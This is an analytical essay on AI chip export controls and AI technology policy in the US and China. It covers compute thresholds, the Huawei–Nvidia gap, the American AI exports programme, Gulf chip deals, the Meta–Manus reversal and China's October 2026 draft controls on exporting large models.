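| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 |
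| H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 900 | 4.8 |

TPP leaves out memory bandwidth, which the last column shows. A chip running a finished model to answer users' questions spends much of its time reading the model's weights from memory, and the H20 reads them faster than the H100. IFP's *The H20 Problem* objected in 2025 to Chinese orders for more than 1.3 million H20s, which it described as over six times the size of Colossus, then the world's largest AI cluster. That comparison seems to be based on the number of chips. The order was equal to about 194,000 H100s by TPP, or roughly one Colossus, but about 1.5 million H100s by memory bandwidth. The H20s were therefore a modest addition to China's capacity for training models and a very large one to its capacity for running them.

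A precise threshold is easier for officials to enforce, but chip designers can also use it to build chips that stay just within the limit. IFP proposes better forecasting and faster updates to the rules. The H800 was legal to export to China for about a year, and the H20 for longer.

### The thresholds in force

The 2023 thresholds still largely determine which chips need a licence for China, but since 15 January 2026 a second set has determined how BIS reviews the applications. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials decide case by case on chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and presume denial for anything faster. The H200 is well below both limits. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, with a TPP of 20,800 according to *BIS Reverses Course*, a blog post by the data-centre contractor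 Introl.

The exporter has to meet several conditions:

- The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and exports must not delay American orders.
- Shipments to China may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to American customers.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment in the United States.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, so that banned organisations cannot use the chips remotely.

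The case-by-case policy applies only to exports from the United States. BIS still presumes against a sale from a warehouse in, say, Singapore.

The newest rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026 and extends the controls to rented chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that they know will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Linked data centres count as one, and the rule has an exception for systems that recommend products or content.

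Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s, or 220 of the newer B300s. Arcee used 2,048 B300s for 33 days to train Trinity Large. The same run would take about ten months on 220 B300s.

The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, where some approved buyers are exempt. In the same document as the rule, BIS repealed the Framework for AI Diffusion, 18 months after announcing that it would. The repeal also removed the general licence for closed model weights, so BIS tightened its control of compute and gave up its broadest control on models on the same day.

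### American engineers in Chinese chip plants

A policy limited to compute can still restrict people. The October 2022 rule also required a licence for any "US person" who helped a plant in China develop or make advanced chips, even if all the equipment was foreign. The term covers American companies, citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, and anyone physically in the United States. The requirement applied to plants making processors at about 16 nanometres or below, working memory at 18 nanometres or below, or flash storage with 128 layers or more. It took effect on 12 October, five days after BIS published the rule.

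ASML immediately told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. The American toolmakers KLA and Lam Research withdrew engineers from the plants of Yangtze Memory, China's leading maker of flash storage. The *Wall Street Journal* counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies, many of whom had worked in Silicon Valley for years before moving to China. They now had to choose between their jobs and their American citizenship. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, seems to have chosen the job. The company's filings long listed Yin as American but by 2025 listed Yin as Chinese.

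In October 2023 BIS exempted Americans who work for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries. The restriction now applies mainly to Americans employed by Chinese firms.

The rule covered people as well as machines because chip plants depend on engineers to install, repair and adjust their equipment. A ban on machines alone would have let Americans keep the existing ones running. The rule did not stop any foreigner from studying or publishing in the United States, which is what supporters of open research care about most. But it did make American citizenship a liability for some of the most experienced people in the Chinese industry, and it no longer applies to those who gave up their citizenship.

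### The compute gap

The size of the American lead depends on how it is measured. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that about 75 per cent of the computing power in its sample of AI supercomputers was in the United States and 15 per cent in China.

The gap in chip production is wider. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) summarises an Epoch AI study, which estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. In H100-equivalents (total TPP divided by the TPP of one H100), Huawei's output would be 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power.

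A third way is to compare the largest sites. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the biggest in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts its November capacity at about 7 per cent of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts it at 81,000 H100-equivalents, which implies about 1.2 million for Colossus 2. Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, whereas an eight-H100 server needs about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, before networking and storage. China has plenty of electricity, so this inefficiency matters less there than it would in many countries.

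These figures are estimates from satellite images of cooling equipment, company statements and what analysts know about the chips. Horinger's estimated capacity rose from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026, doubling about every seven months. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives the same growth rate for the record capacity worldwide. Epoch AI expects Horinger's growth to slow, with capacity reaching only 141,000 in early 2028.

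Chinese companies also use foreign chips, including smuggled and rented ones. According to the Russian trade report *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, from ServerNews, IFP put the total available to them in 2026 at 4.6 million H100-equivalents. IFP also estimated that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training, but that the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind.

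Those two numbers suggest that compute does not decide everything. The largest training runs have been growing four- to fivefold a year, so a sixteenfold advantage in compute should give a lead of nearly two years. Chinese developers seem to be making up about two-thirds of that in other ways. The comparison is rough, because a country's total compute is not the same as the compute used in its largest run. IFP attributes much of the catching up to distillation of American models, and China rejects the accusation that its developers do this aggressively or maliciously.

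### Do the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

The main objection to chip controls is that they give China a reason to build its own industry. A Chinese laboratory that cannot buy Nvidia chips will buy Huawei's instead, report the faults and help to fix them, which will make Huawei's next chip better. If that continues for long enough, the United States will lose both a market and its means of control.

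Some of this is clearly happening. Huawei's share of the Chinese market for AI processors roughly doubled in two years, to a fifth in 2025, according to the Hindustan Times article. The bank UBS expects Chinese firms to supply nearly 90 per cent of the market in 2028, up from 40 per cent in 2025. In August 2025 a Huawei executive said domestic firms had largely overcome the American restrictions, as Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reported, though Huawei has an interest in customers believing that.

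The objection is most convincing when applied to software. Huawei's programming tools are years behind Nvidia's, and when DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips, it had to return to Nvidia, even with Huawei engineers on site. But Nvidia's tools became good largely because leading AI companies used them heavily and exposed their weaknesses. Epoch AI thinks Chinese laboratories could do the same for Huawei, and that export controls push them to use Huawei's tools more.

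Supporters of the controls reply that Huawei is held back by its inability to make enough good chips, not by a lack of demand, and that this is partly due to other American controls. The current Ascend 950 has a TPP of about 8,000, roughly half that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, and its best mass-production process fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the one TSMC will use for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

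Memory is an even tighter limit. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is made by stacking memory chips. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million foreign stacks before the United States restricted their sale in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. China's main producer, CXMT, has begun making a version that South Korean firms started shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei would produce about 1 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia through 2028. If it also smuggled in ten times as much memory as its domestic suppliers could provide, it would reach about 11 per cent.

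*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, makes the same argument more strongly, claiming that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's. This holds for what Huawei can make with Chinese high-bandwidth memory, an amount Epoch AI puts at about one two-hundredth of Nvidia's output in 2026, but it is too pessimistic about Huawei's total output, which is about one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

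The UBS forecast is consistent with this account. Chinese firms can supply 90 per cent of a market and still leave their customers short of chips, because the firms' share also rises when foreign chips stop arriving.

Selling China more American chips probably would not have stopped it from building its own chip industry either. Beijing set up a national fund for chipmaking in 2014, eight years before the first broad controls, and it has discouraged companies from buying the H200 even though Washington now allows some sales. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* quotes Gerard DiPippo of the RAND Corporation, who expects Chinese governments to keep supporting high-tech industries even if the economy is weak. The controls probably made this existing policy more urgent and increased the number of customers willing to buy Chinese chips.

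Neither side can measure well how the controls affect Chinese chipmakers. American Affairs, a policy journal, notes that progress is hard for outsiders to judge because many Chinese chip companies are unlisted and leaks to the press are selective. The available evidence suggests that the controls have helped Huawei find customers while limiting what it can sell them, and that the limits will matter more until about 2030. Epoch AI does not expect China to make its own advanced lithography machines before then. Even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, it estimates that Huawei's output in 2030 would be 12 to 18 per cent of what Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028.

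The forecasts are much less certain after 2030. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits vertically to make up for its older manufacturing process, and its first AI chip of that kind is due in 2030. If the approach works at scale, the supply of good chips will no longer depend on a few firms in countries friendly to the United States. The US government could still count Chinese data centres from satellites, but it could not withhold chips made without American involvement.

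## The case for spreading American AI abroad

If Huawei's chips become good and plentiful in the 2030s, the United States will face a competitor in every country that buys AI. Some American officials and companies think the best preparation is to sell as much American AI abroad as possible before then, because customers Washington turns away will eventually buy from China. They believe the United States is more secure when the world runs on American chips, cloud services and models, and that the government should refuse sales only in narrow cases.

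David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI, defended chip sales to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) as a turning point in making American technology the standard, according to Combs's *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'* (2026). Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, said in April that conceding the Chinese market would be a disservice to the United States, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia would have collected most of the revenue from that market. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, makes the fullest written case for spreading American AI abroad.

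Sacks and the institute disagree about selling to China. According to Woodhouse's critical blog post *The AI Race With China Is a Lie*, Sacks would let Nvidia sell Chinese companies everything except its latest generation of chips. The institute would allow wide sales to other countries but keep high-end chips from China altogether. It would also stop Dutch and Japanese firms from selling China chipmaking machines that it can still buy.

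### Why they expect customers to stay

The institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* bases its argument on software. Nvidia's chips come with CUDA, a set of programming tools that works only with them, and PyTorch, the most popular free library for building AI models, relies heavily on CUDA. A university that buys Nvidia servers therefore teaches its students CUDA. The programs they write run best on Nvidia chips, which gives the next buyer a reason to choose Nvidia. The institute expects the same effect at other levels of the technology. LangChain, a free tool for building AI agents, sends its requests to OpenAI's models unless the developer changes the setting.

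The case for spreading American AI abroad uses mobile telephony as its historical example. The American standard, CDMA, was technically better, but the European one, GSM, signed up more companies and had over 90 per cent of the market by 2014. The example could just as easily suggest that a cheap Chinese model would beat a better American one.

Ties to American software can also weaken. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a House committee, Chan (2026) notes that Huawei has made its latest chips more compatible with Nvidia's CUDA software so that Chinese developers can switch to them more easily.

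### One package, offered for sale

The AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, made export promotion one of its three pillars. It called on the Commerce and State Departments to work with industry on "secure, full-stack AI export packages" for allies, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. That same month, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program.

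Commerce invited applications from April to June 2026. In the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), it asked for groups of companies, each led by an American firm with experience abroad. A group did not need a buyer yet, but it had to offer all five layers of the "stack" that Trump later used to define AI security in NSPM-11:

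| Layer | Main condition on origin |
|---|---|
| Chips, servers, cloud services | 51 per cent American content normally suffices. The group must disclose Chinese suppliers |
| Data pipelines and labelling | No supplier based in China or another "country of concern", or majority-owned from one |
| Models | Owner at least 51 per cent American, with no Chinese control. An American firm may also supply and support an allied country's open-weight model |
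| Security | Same as for data |
| Applications | Same as for data |

In exceptional cases a foreign company can supply most of the hardware, or the model, for a package sold in its own country. The list does not include skilled people, and neither does NSPM-11, though a group may offer to train local workers.

Successful groups go on a menu that American diplomats show to foreign buyers. They may also get faster review of export licences and referrals to federal lenders, but Commerce guarantees neither a licence nor a loan.

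Commerce received 78 applications and, on 16 November 2026, named the first 33 groups. By then the program was called the American SI Exports Program, because Trump had ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". According to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*, 19 companies lead the 33 groups. From 30 November, companies could also apply for help with a single deal and offer only the layers that deal needed.

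Salesforce, which sells business software, leads one group. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, describes a package that runs on Salesforce's cloud system, with Informatica managing the data and models from Salesforce and other companies running the AI agents. Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. This is the weakness Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) identify in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, where they warn that the government may approve deals that companies would have pursued anyway.

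The programme is more likely to matter where Washington can change a buyer's mind. Huawei has bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government, and NDTV reported in September that American officials were rushing to make a counteroffer. Such an offer may need cheap finance, and the programme has no money of its own. The America First Policy Institute wants two federal lenders, the Export-Import Bank and the International Development Finance Corporation, to reserve about $75 billion for it. Both lenders have other priorities, including critical minerals.

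### Chips for the Gulf

The largest sales so far have come from agreements between governments. During Trump's visit to the UAE in May 2025, the two countries announced a five-gigawatt AI campus. On 23 November 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028. Up to 100,000 would go to QAI, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 to American-operated data centres in Qatar (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026).

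The Framework for AI Diffusion would have given Qatar a basic quota of about 50,000 chips for 2025 to 2027, although trusted operators could have brought in more. Some of the current conditions are similar. The Qatari buyers must control physical and remote access and check who their customers are, and BIS will monitor them. The main change is that Commerce now negotiates the number of chips with each government.

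### Pax Silica

Selling American AI also requires a supply of materials that China cannot cut off. In September 2025 Washington extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese firms. Ten days later Beijing threatened export controls on products made anywhere in the world with Chinese rare earths, a group of metals used in chips and magnets. Washington then suspended the subsidiary rule for a year.

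The State Department launched Pax Silica two months after Beijing's threat. More than 20 governments, including Japan, South Korea, India, the United Kingdom and the UAE, have joined by signing a declaration on reliable AI supply chains. Taiwan takes part without signing. The initiative covers minerals, energy, chip manufacturing and data centres. In August 2026 the department added a programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods among members, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

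The declaration is mostly a promise to cooperate. In March the department said it would seek $250 million for a Pax Silica fund, which it hopes will attract private investors. A Western mine for critical minerals takes 14 years on average to open, so the initiative will probably not end American chipmakers' reliance on Chinese rare earths this decade.

### The H20 and H200 decisions

The same reasoning led the administration to allow some sales to China. In July 2025, three months after it began requiring licences for Nvidia's H20, it told the company it would grant them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology. In August Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

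In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the much faster H200. BIS changed its licensing policy in January, setting conditions on testing, customer checks and volume that still apply. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. The government also takes a larger share of the proceeds, through a 25 per cent tariff charged when the chips arrive in the United States for the required testing.

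Lock-in works only if the customer is willing to buy, and the Chinese government has refused. Washington approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the quarter to 25 October 2026, but on 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it was no longer shipping them and gave no reason. According to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, Beijing had held back approval for large imports, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong.

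### What developers abroad use

There is good evidence that many developers do not mostly use American models. OpenRouter is a service that lets developers send requests to many companies' models through one account. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, an article critical of export controls, report that Chinese open-weight models had less than 2 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 and roughly 61 per cent of usage among its top models in 2026. This suggests that lock-in does not extend from chips to models, because if it did, countries that buy American hardware would also mostly use American models.

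The 61 per cent is a share of the top models' usage, not of all traffic, so it is not directly comparable with the 2 per cent. Graylin and Rosenwasser do not say how many models they include in the top group. If that group carried half of all traffic, for example, and Chinese models had 20 per cent of the rest, the Chinese share of all traffic would be about 40 per cent.

OpenRouter's figures also have wider limits:

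- They count tokens, not money or users. A company that sends bulk work to a cheap Chinese model and a few difficult questions to Claude will appear mostly as a user of Chinese AI.
- They leave out requests that go directly to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and everything people type into those companies' apps. Developers who use a routing service are probably the ones most willing to switch.
- The share covers American developers as well as foreign ones.

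Other measures also show wide use of Chinese models. Chan reports that they have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and that developers have built more new models on them. But downloads leave out closed models, and American companies still earn far more from their models. The America First Policy Institute points out that Transsion, Africa's largest phone maker, installs Chinese models by default, which it says affects over 40 per cent of the continent's smartphone users, though some may never use them.

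None of these figures measures the Chinese share of all AI use outside the United States and China, but they do show that a customer can depend on American chips without depending on American models. The UAE's national model, K2-Think, builds on Alibaba's Qwen, although Sacks presents the country as a success for American technology. Singapore's national model and the customer-service agent of the American company Airbnb also build on Qwen. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American infrastructure abroad helps Chinese models spread.

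Changing chips can mean rewriting and retesting a lot of software, while a developer who uses a routing service can often change models by editing one line. The exports programme bars Chinese models from its packages, but a buyer can install one later. The America First Policy Institute suggests requiring some of the data centres to run American models and checking this with security features built into Nvidia's chips. That would help American developers but make the offer less attractive to governments that want to choose their own models. American companies could compete more directly by releasing better open-weight models, and Chan wants the government to consider paying them to do so.

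### Do the sales add to China's computing power?

The most serious objection is that selling chips abroad can strengthen the rival the policy is meant to contain. In the case of direct sales to China, the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would provide about two-thirds as much total processing performance as the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

Huang replied that if Nvidia stays out, its Chinese competitors will take the market. That would be a good answer if each H200 replaced a Huawei chip. But as long as Huawei cannot meet demand, Chinese companies will probably buy every chip it can make and the H200s as well, so H200 sales will mostly add to China's computing power and do little to build loyalty to Nvidia.

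The case for selling to other countries is stronger. China makes so few AI chips that each one Huawei exports is one fewer for Chinese laboratories, so an American data centre in Egypt does not free up many chips for Huawei to sell elsewhere. The danger is that Chinese companies rent the American chips. ByteDance has used a data centre in Malaysia with 36,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which was legal at the time. Those chips provide about a hundred times the computing power at which BIS now requires a licence. BIS says operators that already supply Chinese companies above that limit have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence. However, ByteDance may be able to keep some of the capacity under the rule's exception for recommendation systems.

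Sacks called fears that chips in the UAE would reach China "bogus", and argued that Iran would not be bombing the country's data centres if they served China. This is weak evidence, since a data centre could rent chips to a Chinese company without Iran knowing or caring. A better reply to those fears is that the seller can set conditions. The America First Policy Institute proposes that large data centres verify their customers and that chips report their location, much as the Framework for AI Diffusion would have required trusted operators to prove where their chips were. Location checks would catch smuggling but not remote rental, because rented chips never move. For rental, the institute suggests monitoring the traffic between racks of servers, which is much heavier when a customer is training a model than when it is only running one.

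## The Chinese government's case

Beijing has held back approval for large imports of Nvidia's H200 chip even though Chinese laboratories are short of computing power, partly because Chinese leaders regard dependence on a foreign supplier as a danger in itself. They also worry about losing Chinese technology, data and engineers, so the government limits what leaves the country. Open-weight models have been the main exception to those limits, but officials began to reconsider that exception in 2026.

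### One concept of security

On 15 April 2014 Xi Jinping told the first meeting of the Central National Security Commission, a Communist Party body he chairs, that China needed a "holistic" view of national security. In the published speech, *A Holistic View of National Security* (Xi, 2021), he told the Party to make security its top priority to secure its leadership role. Officials still repeat his formula, reproduced in Henan University's *A Holistic View of National Security*, that the people's security is the purpose, political security the root and economic security the foundation, with military, cultural and social security as safeguards. Political security means above all that the Party stays in power.

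Xi named eleven fields of national security in 2014, including science and technology, and information. The concept now covers about twenty, including finance, food, the deep sea, AI and data, according to The Tribune's *China's new national security, White paper reveals paranoia*.

Chinese officials can start from a doctrine that already links chips, models, data and engineers as one problem, whereas American officials had to argue for that link step by step. In securitisation theory's terms, the Party accepted the declaration of a threat in advance, so a ministry can act on a new technology without a new emergency. The doctrine gives less guidance when its parts conflict. Economic security favours buying the best chips and selling Chinese AI abroad, while technological security can be a reason to avoid both.

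*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, describes how Beijing has settled such conflicts since 2017. Leaders give companies room to grow when they think China is behind in technology and reassert control when they feel strong. They relaxed control after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Their confidence returned after the success of DeepSeek's R1 model in early 2025, although a weak economy gave them a reason to stay lenient. Singer and Sheehan mainly mean ideological control, but the pattern suggests that Beijing would also guard AI more closely as Chinese models catch up, and most of what it did in 2026 is consistent with that.

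### Self-reliance and the charge of containment

China's five-year plans turn the doctrine into industrial policy. The plan for 2021 to 2025 made self-reliance in science and technology a strategic support for national development. In October 2025 the Party's leadership called for the next plan, which runs to 2030, to use "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in computer chips and other core technologies. In a white paper on national security, the Chinese government (2025) wrote that it relies on the country's own strength to meet security challenges. From this point of view, every American export control is further proof that China should not depend on American suppliers.

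The same white paper rejects "overstretching" the concept of security and using it to justify coercion, which is China's usual complaint about Washington. On the day in May 2025 when BIS announced the end of the Framework for AI Diffusion, it also warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export rules. China's commerce ministry replied that the United States was abusing export controls "to contain and suppress China" (statement reproduced in Bishop, 2025, *Anger over Ascend guidance and "AI containment"*). It added that anyone who helped to implement the American measures might be breaking China's law against foreign sanctions. A data-centre company in Malaysia could therefore get into trouble with Washington for using Huawei's chips, and with Beijing for refusing them on Washington's instructions. The Chinese government has since rejected American complaints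 about distillation on the same ground and threatened "countermeasures" (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*).

American conduct gives the charge some support. Washington allowed sales of the H20 and then the H200 to China and took a share of the proceeds, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that such chips were too dangerous to sell. Many American officials also say they want to keep a lead over China. But a government can want a lead for sincere security reasons, and a policy can both contain a rival and protect against a real threat.

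The charge would also be more convincing if Beijing did not use similar tools. In October 2025, only months after the white paper, it threatened to control foreign products made with Chinese rare earths. Chinese officials could answer that they were retaliating, and that having a broad concept of security at home is different from using security to coerce other states. That distinction is much harder to defend once China uses a list of its technologies to restrict what foreign companies can buy.

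### Limits on foreign chips

Self-reliance in chips needs customers as well as factories. In November 2025 Reuters reported that the Chinese authorities had told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove their foreign chips or cancel orders for them, and officials would decide case by case on projects that were further along. Trivium, a firm that analyses Chinese policy, points out in its newsletter *Doing Their Own Work Well* that the vast majority of Chinese data centres take some state money, so only a small group of private companies that build their own would escape the rule.

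Beijing issued this as guidance rather than as a public regulation, so it can quietly let in some foreign chips if Chinese ones fall short. This flexibility helps explain why it let in some H200s in 2026 but never approved large imports. Its caution leaves China short of chips for now, because Huawei cannot yet make enough to fill the gap.

Chinese chips also use more electricity, and technology companies complained to regulators about the cost. Local governments responded with subsidies that cut the energy bills of some of the largest data centres by up to half, according to a *Financial Times* report that Trivium quotes. Huawei's site at Horinger needs roughly 60 per cent more electricity than Nvidia servers for the same computing power, so with the full subsidy its electricity bill would be lower than that of an Nvidia site paying the ordinary price. The subsidy removes one reason for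 Chinese companies to resist switching, though it does not improve the speed or supply of Huawei's chips.

### The technology catalogue up to 2025

China's main legal tool for keeping technology in the country is the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. The commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and the science ministry have revised it repeatedly since 2001. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) explains that Chinese law sorts technology into three classes. Companies may not export prohibited technology, they need a licence to export restricted technology, and they only have to register contracts for the rest.

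The catalogue first became important for AI in August 2020, when the Chinese government added recommendation algorithms to it and so gained a say over the sale of TikTok.

Most later additions concerned minerals and batteries. In July 2025 the ministries added methods for extracting gallium and lithium and for making certain battery materials, and removed traditional Chinese architectural techniques (Geopolitechs, *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, 2025). The research centre CSET, introducing its translation of the *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), took the battery entries as a sign that China was confident of leading the world in those technologies. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes the recent catalogue as a list of technologies that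 give China leverage because other countries depend on them.

### Manus

Manus is an AI agent that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Butterfly Effect, the Chinese start-up behind it, moved to Singapore in July 2025. By the end of the year it reported annual recurring revenue of $100 million, growing by 20 per cent a month, according to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*. In December the American company Meta bought the start-up and began to build the start-up's technology into the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta's $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) gives the price as around $2 billion.

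On 8 January 2026 MOFCOM spokesperson He Yadong said that the ministry and other departments would look into the deal. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's top planning agency, then opened a security review, citing possible data transfers and foreign ownership of services that operate in China.

In March the authorities barred two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026). This comes from press reports, including one in the *Financial Times*.

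On 27 April, the NDRC's investment review office issued a one-line decision that prohibited foreign investment in Manus "in accordance with laws and regulations" and required the parties to withdraw the transaction (Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*). The office did not name Meta (OPB, 2026, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*). It acted under foreign investment rules that took effect in 2021. Zhou (2026), a lawyer, thinks this was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign purchase in China's AI sector under those rules (*The Meta-Manus deal*).

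By then Meta had owned the company for about four months and had integrated its operations, as the law firm O'Melveny noted in *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026). The parties could return the shares and the money, but Meta's engineers could hardly forget what they had learned. The order was probably more useful to Beijing as a warning to other founders that moving a company to Singapore would not put it beyond the reach of Chinese law.

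The government treated technology, data, capital and people as parts of one case. The review covered data and ownership, and the exit bans kept the founders in China while it was under way. In April the NDRC also said it would examine foreign investment in Chinese AI companies much more closely, particularly American investment. A leading Chinese laboratory that wants American money will probably now need official approval. US Treasury rules also restrict American investment in Chinese AI companies, so such a deal may face obstacles from both governments.

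### The October 2026 draft

On 16 October 2026, MOFCOM and the science ministry issued *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement 48, which proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue. Twenty-three concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters, and the rest are in biomedicine and solar power. The ministries would ban exports of six of the AI technologies and require licences for the other 17. They took comments until 15 November.

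A large model would need a licence if it met any one of three tests:

- its developer used at least 10^26 calculations to train it;
- it has at least two trillion weights;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, safety or amount of use.

The licence would cover the weights and also the source code, the design and the methods for training the model and running it faster.

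BIS used the first threshold in its own January 2025 control on model weights. According to ChinaTalk, no Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 had reached it, and the largest had used about a fifth as much computing power. The second test matters more at present because four Chinese models pass it, including Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights from the Beijing company Moonshot AI.

The two tests give such different results because many Chinese developers build mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their sub-networks for each token. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six calculations per active weight per token. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has, as its name indicates, 2.4 trillion weights, of which about 95 billion are active at a time. If Alibaba trained it on 33 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek did for a version of V4, the run would take:

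6 × 95 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 1.9 × 10^25 calculations

This is well below the first threshold. A model of the same size that used all its weights for every token would need about 25 times as much computation, far above the threshold. A count of calculations alone would therefore miss the best Chinese models. The third test is the vaguest, because the ministries name no ranking body and a model might qualify by reaching the top ten on a single narrow measure.

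Whether a company needs a licence would also depend on how it takes the technology abroad. The table combines the ministry's explanations with the summary in Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's briefing:

| What a Chinese company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use a restricted model through an app or programming interface | Outside the controls |
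| Installs a restricted model on its own cloud servers abroad | Licence, which can be automatic |
| Installs a restricted model on another company's servers abroad | Licence |
| Publishes the weights of a restricted model | Licence, which can be automatic |
| Exports technology that is already public | Outside the controls |
| Exports a model trained on "important data" | Licence, with exceptions |
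| Exports a model trained on "core data", the most sensitive class | Banned |
| Exports AI that writes and disguises malicious code able to attack critical systems | Banned |

The draft's entries on training data link controls on data to controls on models. China already restricts the transfer of important data abroad, but under the draft, a model could be controlled because of the data used to train it, even if none of that data left the country. Jincheng Tongda & Neal list two exceptions, one for important data that is lawfully public and another for important data that makes up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training data, provided that the model does not reproduce it and meets other conditions. For a model trained on 33 trillion tokens, 0.1 per cent is 33 billion tokens, roughly the length of 300,000 books.

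The announcement's registration requirement took effect at once. Until the final catalogue is in force, companies must register with MOFCOM before they export any of the 40 technologies, and must also register exports already under way. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions. Companies must register if they sell the technology abroad, license it to foreigners, or if the owner or controller of technology in China becomes a foreign entity. ChinaTalk thinks the last provision brings cases like Manus under export control. Under that provision, Manus might have had to register its technology when it moved to Singapore, months before Meta's purchase.

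A MOFCOM spokesperson gave safety as the main reason for the AI controls. The state newspaper Global Times, in *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, reported the spokesperson's warning that attackers could use such technology against critical infrastructure, and that it could threaten national security if "non-state actors or malicious entities" acquired it. The spokesperson also said, in the ministry's published answers to reporters, that the revision was routine and not aimed at any country.

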